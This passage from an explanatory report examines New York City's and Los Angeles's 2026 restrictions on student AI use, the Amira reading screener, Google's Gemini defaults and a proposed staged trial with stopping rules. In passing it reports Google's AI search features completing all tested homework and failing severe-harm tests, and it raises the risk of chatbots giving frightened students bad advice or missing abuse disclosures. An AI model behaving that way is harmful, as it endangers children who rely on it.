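| High school | Five pilots, career courses and lessons about AI | Same restriction as other grades |
| Test for resuming use | None published | None published |

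Up to 50,000 New York City high school students can join the pilots, in at most five classes per school, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). A trained educator must supervise them directly, and the city bans companion chatbots in every grade. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* sets expected weekly use for each tool, starting at 15 minutes for Quill, which supports reading and writing. Students may use Edia, the maths tool, only in class, not for homework. At 13, Tess would be too young for the pilots, and even an older student couldn't have used Edia at 7.40 in the evening.

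New York City officials said they would turn off the AI in products schools already used, and remove any product whose AI they couldn't turn off. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that officials had not named the 38 programs affected, and had admitted having little hard data on how much AI schools were using. Without that data, the city will struggle to measure what the ban changed, but anyone with a student account could check whether the AI features are off.

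Los Angeles previously let students aged 13 and over use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship. Its new restriction surprised school board members, according to Dale in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. The district uses filtering software to block websites and apps categorised as AI tools. The block also applies when a student signs in to a district profile on a personal device, but otherwise students can use AI on their own phones and laptops. Filtering by category may also miss AI inside a website listed as something else.

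Neither city has set out what evidence would end its restrictions. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani said the city would extend or amend the policy depending on the results. He had not seen a study showing benefits for elementary and middle school students, apart from research paid for by companies that stand to profit. That suggests independent evidence of learning would count, but the city hasn't said how much it would need. Its software review covers only privacy and security so far, though the city has promised to add bias and effectiveness. A coalition of parents, educators and others will make recommendations in April 2027.

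Los Angeles told K-12 Dive that its restrictions would stay in place while it reviewed instructional use and safeguards. A committee will make recommendations by the end of the school year.

New York's pilots will provide little evidence about the students it has banned from using AI, because a writing tool that suits a 16-year-old may not suit an 8-year-old. Without an agreed test, the decision to resume may depend mostly on who is in charge. New York and Los Angeles both blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" it by May 2023, and that Los Angeles was considering looser rules by August. Los Angeles launched its ill-fated chatbot, Ed, in March 2024.

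### What students might lose by waiting

Richard Buery, who leads the Robin Hood Foundation, an anti-poverty charity in New York, opposed a "blanket one-year AI ban, without exceptions". In Route Fifty's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026), he cites educators who use technology to generate lessons for parents to use at home and to get students faster feedback. The policy does have exceptions, and teachers may still plan lessons with AI. His objection is stronger for feedback, because New York doesn't let teachers grade with AI.

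Most students may lose little if schools pause AI tutors for a year. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* describes a review of tutoring research in which results were strongest for AI that supported human tutors and much less convincing for AI tutoring alone. In two randomised trials, 40% to 47% of students never opened the AI platform, and the others used it for an average of two to five minutes a week. Even the 15 minutes a week that New York expects for Quill is at least three times that average.

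Some students could lose much more by waiting. A student who needs AI-based software to communicate can't wait a year for proof that it raises test scores, so New York has good reason to exempt assistive technology.

### Amira in New Mexico

In *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, former Google executive Jaime Casap argues that bans could also take away help with early reading. Casap defends New Mexico's use of Amira, software that listens to 5- and 6-year-olds read aloud and flags their mistakes for teachers. The state, whose fourth graders have the lowest reading scores in the country, adopted Amira in 2025.

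In its first school year, Amira flagged 16.7% of first graders as showing signs of dyslexia, in line with national estimates. The previous screener had flagged 45%. If about 17% of the children really had dyslexia and the previous screener found them all, it wrongly flagged about 28% of first graders. Casap concludes that nearly half the state's six-year-olds had been wrongly labeled, but that would be true only if the previous screener had been wrong about every child it flagged.

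A realistic total also doesn't show that Amira flagged the right children. Suppose 167 of 1,000 first graders have dyslexia and Amira flags 167, but only 100 of those flags are correct. Amira would have missed 67 children who need help. The old screener might have flagged 450 and missed only 17. To find out which is better, the state would have to compare both sets of flags with specialists' diagnoses.

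Most of the local objections concern privacy. Thirty-five state lawmakers asked what happens to the children's voice recordings, and schools in Santa Fe and Los Alamos paused the screener because parents worried that Amira was using the recordings to train commercial products. The state initially required every district to use Amira but now lets districts opt out. Casap also accepts that speech recognition can misjudge children with accents, a serious weakness in a state where many first graders speak another language at home. A contract could settle how the recordings are used, and a test with children who have different accents could measure the errors, both in less than five years.

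Casap, whose mother came from Argentina, points out that schools used to sort children like him by teachers' impressions, with no audit trail. Teachers also make mistakes, and theirs may be harder to find than a screener's.

Casap writes that New York's policy targets chatbots, not Amira, but city officials named Amira among the products whose AI they would turn off. A New York council member said dozens of parents had complained about children talking into AI programs to learn to read. A district that wants to allow a screener but ban a chatbot should describe what each tool does, because officials and vendors can disagree about what "generative AI" covers.

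### Will students use consumer tools instead?

If schools block AI, students may turn to consumer products that no teacher supervises. In Education Week's *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026), one educator says nearly all his students already have Gemini on their phones, so what matters is "who is learning to use AI". Three quarters of American children aged 9 to 17 use the AI summaries in search results, according to PBS News' *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds*.

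These figures show that consumer use is common, but not that a school ban increases it. A student who loses an AI maths tutor might open ChatGPT, ask a friend or do the worksheet alone. Researchers could test the claim by surveying students in Los Angeles and in neighbouring districts without a ban, and comparing how their use at home changes over the year.

Even if students do switch, they may lose less protection than supporters of school tools think, because some of those tools don't alert staff either. But if Tess typed a message on her own phone, her school would have no record of it.

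Access could become less equal with or without a ban. During a ban, students whose parents can teach them to use AI well may get ahead of the rest. Fairplay's signatories fear that without one, poorer schools will rely on AI tutors while richer ones keep human teachers.

### What the Stanford review can show

*Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, 2026) describes a Stanford review from November 2026 that examined 1,686 papers and found only 52 studies, about 3%, that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

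The review therefore supports Mamdani's demand for better evidence of benefits, but not the claim that AI generally damages learning. It is much less useful on safety, because a trial that measures only test scores won't record whether a chatbot gave a frightened student bad advice.

Even a trial that looked for serious harm could easily miss it. If researchers followed 500 students and none came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as one student in 167, by the rule of three. At that rate, about 3,600 of the students covered by New York's ban would be seriously harmed.

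### Can a school refuse Google's AI?

In August 2026, Google switched on its Gemini chatbot for many students who use Google Classroom. After an outcry, it announced new terms on 3 November. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Google will cut off search access for students at schools* that Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Google Search will stay off for school students until an administrator turns each one on. But Google builds AI into Search, so a school that refuses AI altogether will lose Search as well. Google plans to start blocking students in January, according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools*.

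Google presents the change as giving schools more control. Chris Phillips, who runs its education business, wrote that schools "should have control over AI in their classrooms". Google also said it was making Search better for learning by giving step-by-step guidance instead of quick answers. It told PBS News that its AI search features were an "incredibly useful way for kids and teens to learn".

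Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, accused Google of using its search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI. In a letter in early December, 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate, Keierleber reports.

The new default for Gemini is an improvement because an administrator now has to decide whether students get it. Search is a harder case, because a district that wants students to look up the causes of the First World War would have to accept AI features that can also write the essay. Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* reports that these features completed all 180 homework assignments in its tests and failed in all five categories of severe harm.

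Districts have partly worked around the lack of an off switch. Officials in Los Angeles quietly disabled the AI summaries in Google's search results on school devices. A school librarians' leader told K-12 Dive that many other districts have stopped students from chatting with the summaries. They probably used their own filters, since Google offered no setting for this. Keierleber doesn't report whether the Los Angeles block will still work in January.

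A school can therefore refuse Google's AI, but it may have to give up Google Search or maintain a workaround. Los Angeles has the technical staff to try a workaround. The rural district with one technology coordinator would have more trouble, although it could switch to another search engine. New York requires the removal of any product whose AI cannot be turned off, which would seem to exclude Google Search for younger students. Other products are likely to raise the same problem. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) describes a full ban as very difficult technically because so many digital tools now include AI.

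### Where the two sides really differ

People disagree about whether a teacher's supervision is enough while the evidence is still weak. Justin Spelhaug, who oversees Microsoft's work with schools, told Keierleber that AI can hinder students when schools use it casually without teachers' oversight. He said it can be valuable when it helps students explore what they are studying. Fairplay's signatories doubt that teachers can keep up.

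Time limits make supervision more realistic. If 25 students each use Edia for 20 minutes a week and get one reply a minute, they receive 500 replies a week. A teacher who spent 12 seconds on each could read them all in 100 minutes. With five such classes, reading every reply would take more than eight hours a week, so the teacher would have to read a sample and would probably miss rare, dangerous replies.

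The sides also disagree about tools for teachers. Fairplay's statement mainly concerns products that students use, but one passage extends the pause to all generative AI products that "impact children", which could include a marking tool. New York lets teachers plan with AI but forbids them to use it for grading, monitoring behaviour, or decisions about placement and promotion. This distinction seems sensible because a teacher can correct a lesson plan before anyone uses it, but errors in AI marks and bias in behaviour plans are much harder to spot.

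No test could establish that an AI tool is "absolutely safe". If testers checked 100,000 replies and found nothing harmful, the true rate of harmful replies could still be about one in 33,000. At that rate, a school whose students sent 8,000 messages a week might see one harmful reply a month. Textbooks, school trips and human tutors could not meet a standard of absolute safety either.

Fairplay's more recent proposal, the Student-First AI Policy, sets a standard that a good product could meet. Casap also wants schools to separate products with evidence from those without it. The main remaining disagreement is about what students should do while researchers gather that evidence and who should be exposed to the products first.

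### A staged trial with stopping rules

One compromise is to let a few students use a tool under conditions that become less strict only as it passes each stage. For an AI maths tutor, the stages could be:

1. Staff send scripted messages from dummy accounts, and no student uses the tutor until it passes.
2. About 200 students whose parents have agreed use it in lessons for ten weeks, with a teacher in the room and someone reading every conversation the same day.
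3. More schools join, with half of them, chosen at random, starting a term later so that researchers can compare results.
4. Students use it for homework, but only at times when someone is on duty to answer alerts.

The second stage takes a manageable amount of time. If each student sends eight messages a week, the readers have 16,000 exchanges to check. At 12 seconds each, that takes about 53 hours, or a little over five hours a week.

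The district should write the stopping rules before the trial begins and give the decision to stop to someone who didn't choose the product. If the tutor misses a clear disclosure of abuse, the district should stop the trial that day and resume it only after the vendor has fixed the fault and the tutor has passed the scripted test again. If the vendor changes the model, the tutor should return to the first stage. If fewer than half the students are using the tutor after six weeks, the district should end the trial, because the tutor is unlikely to help enough of them to justify the risk.

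New York's high school pilots already have some of these features, including supervision, limits on use and a date for recommendations. But the city's policy page mentions no stopping rules or comparison group, and describes the evaluation plan as limited and still in development.

Fairplay's signatories would probably object that any such trial is an experiment on children. They have a point, because a stopping rule takes effect only after something goes wrong. Parental consent and an equally good alternative without AI would make the trial fairer, but they wouldn't prevent the first harmful reply. Having staff read every message may also discourage students from asking honest questions, so the tutor could look safer in the trial than it would be afterward.

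Vendors and keen teachers might object that the process is too slow. If a vendor replaces its model every few months, a tutor could keep returning to the first stage and never reach the fourth. The district could shorten the delay by repeating only the scripted test after minor updates, but it might then miss a fault that appears only with real students.

A trial can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The Parabola Center warns that AI products are hard to remove once students and teachers rely on them every day. The district could reduce this risk by ending the trial on a fixed date unless the school board has seen the published results and votes to continue.
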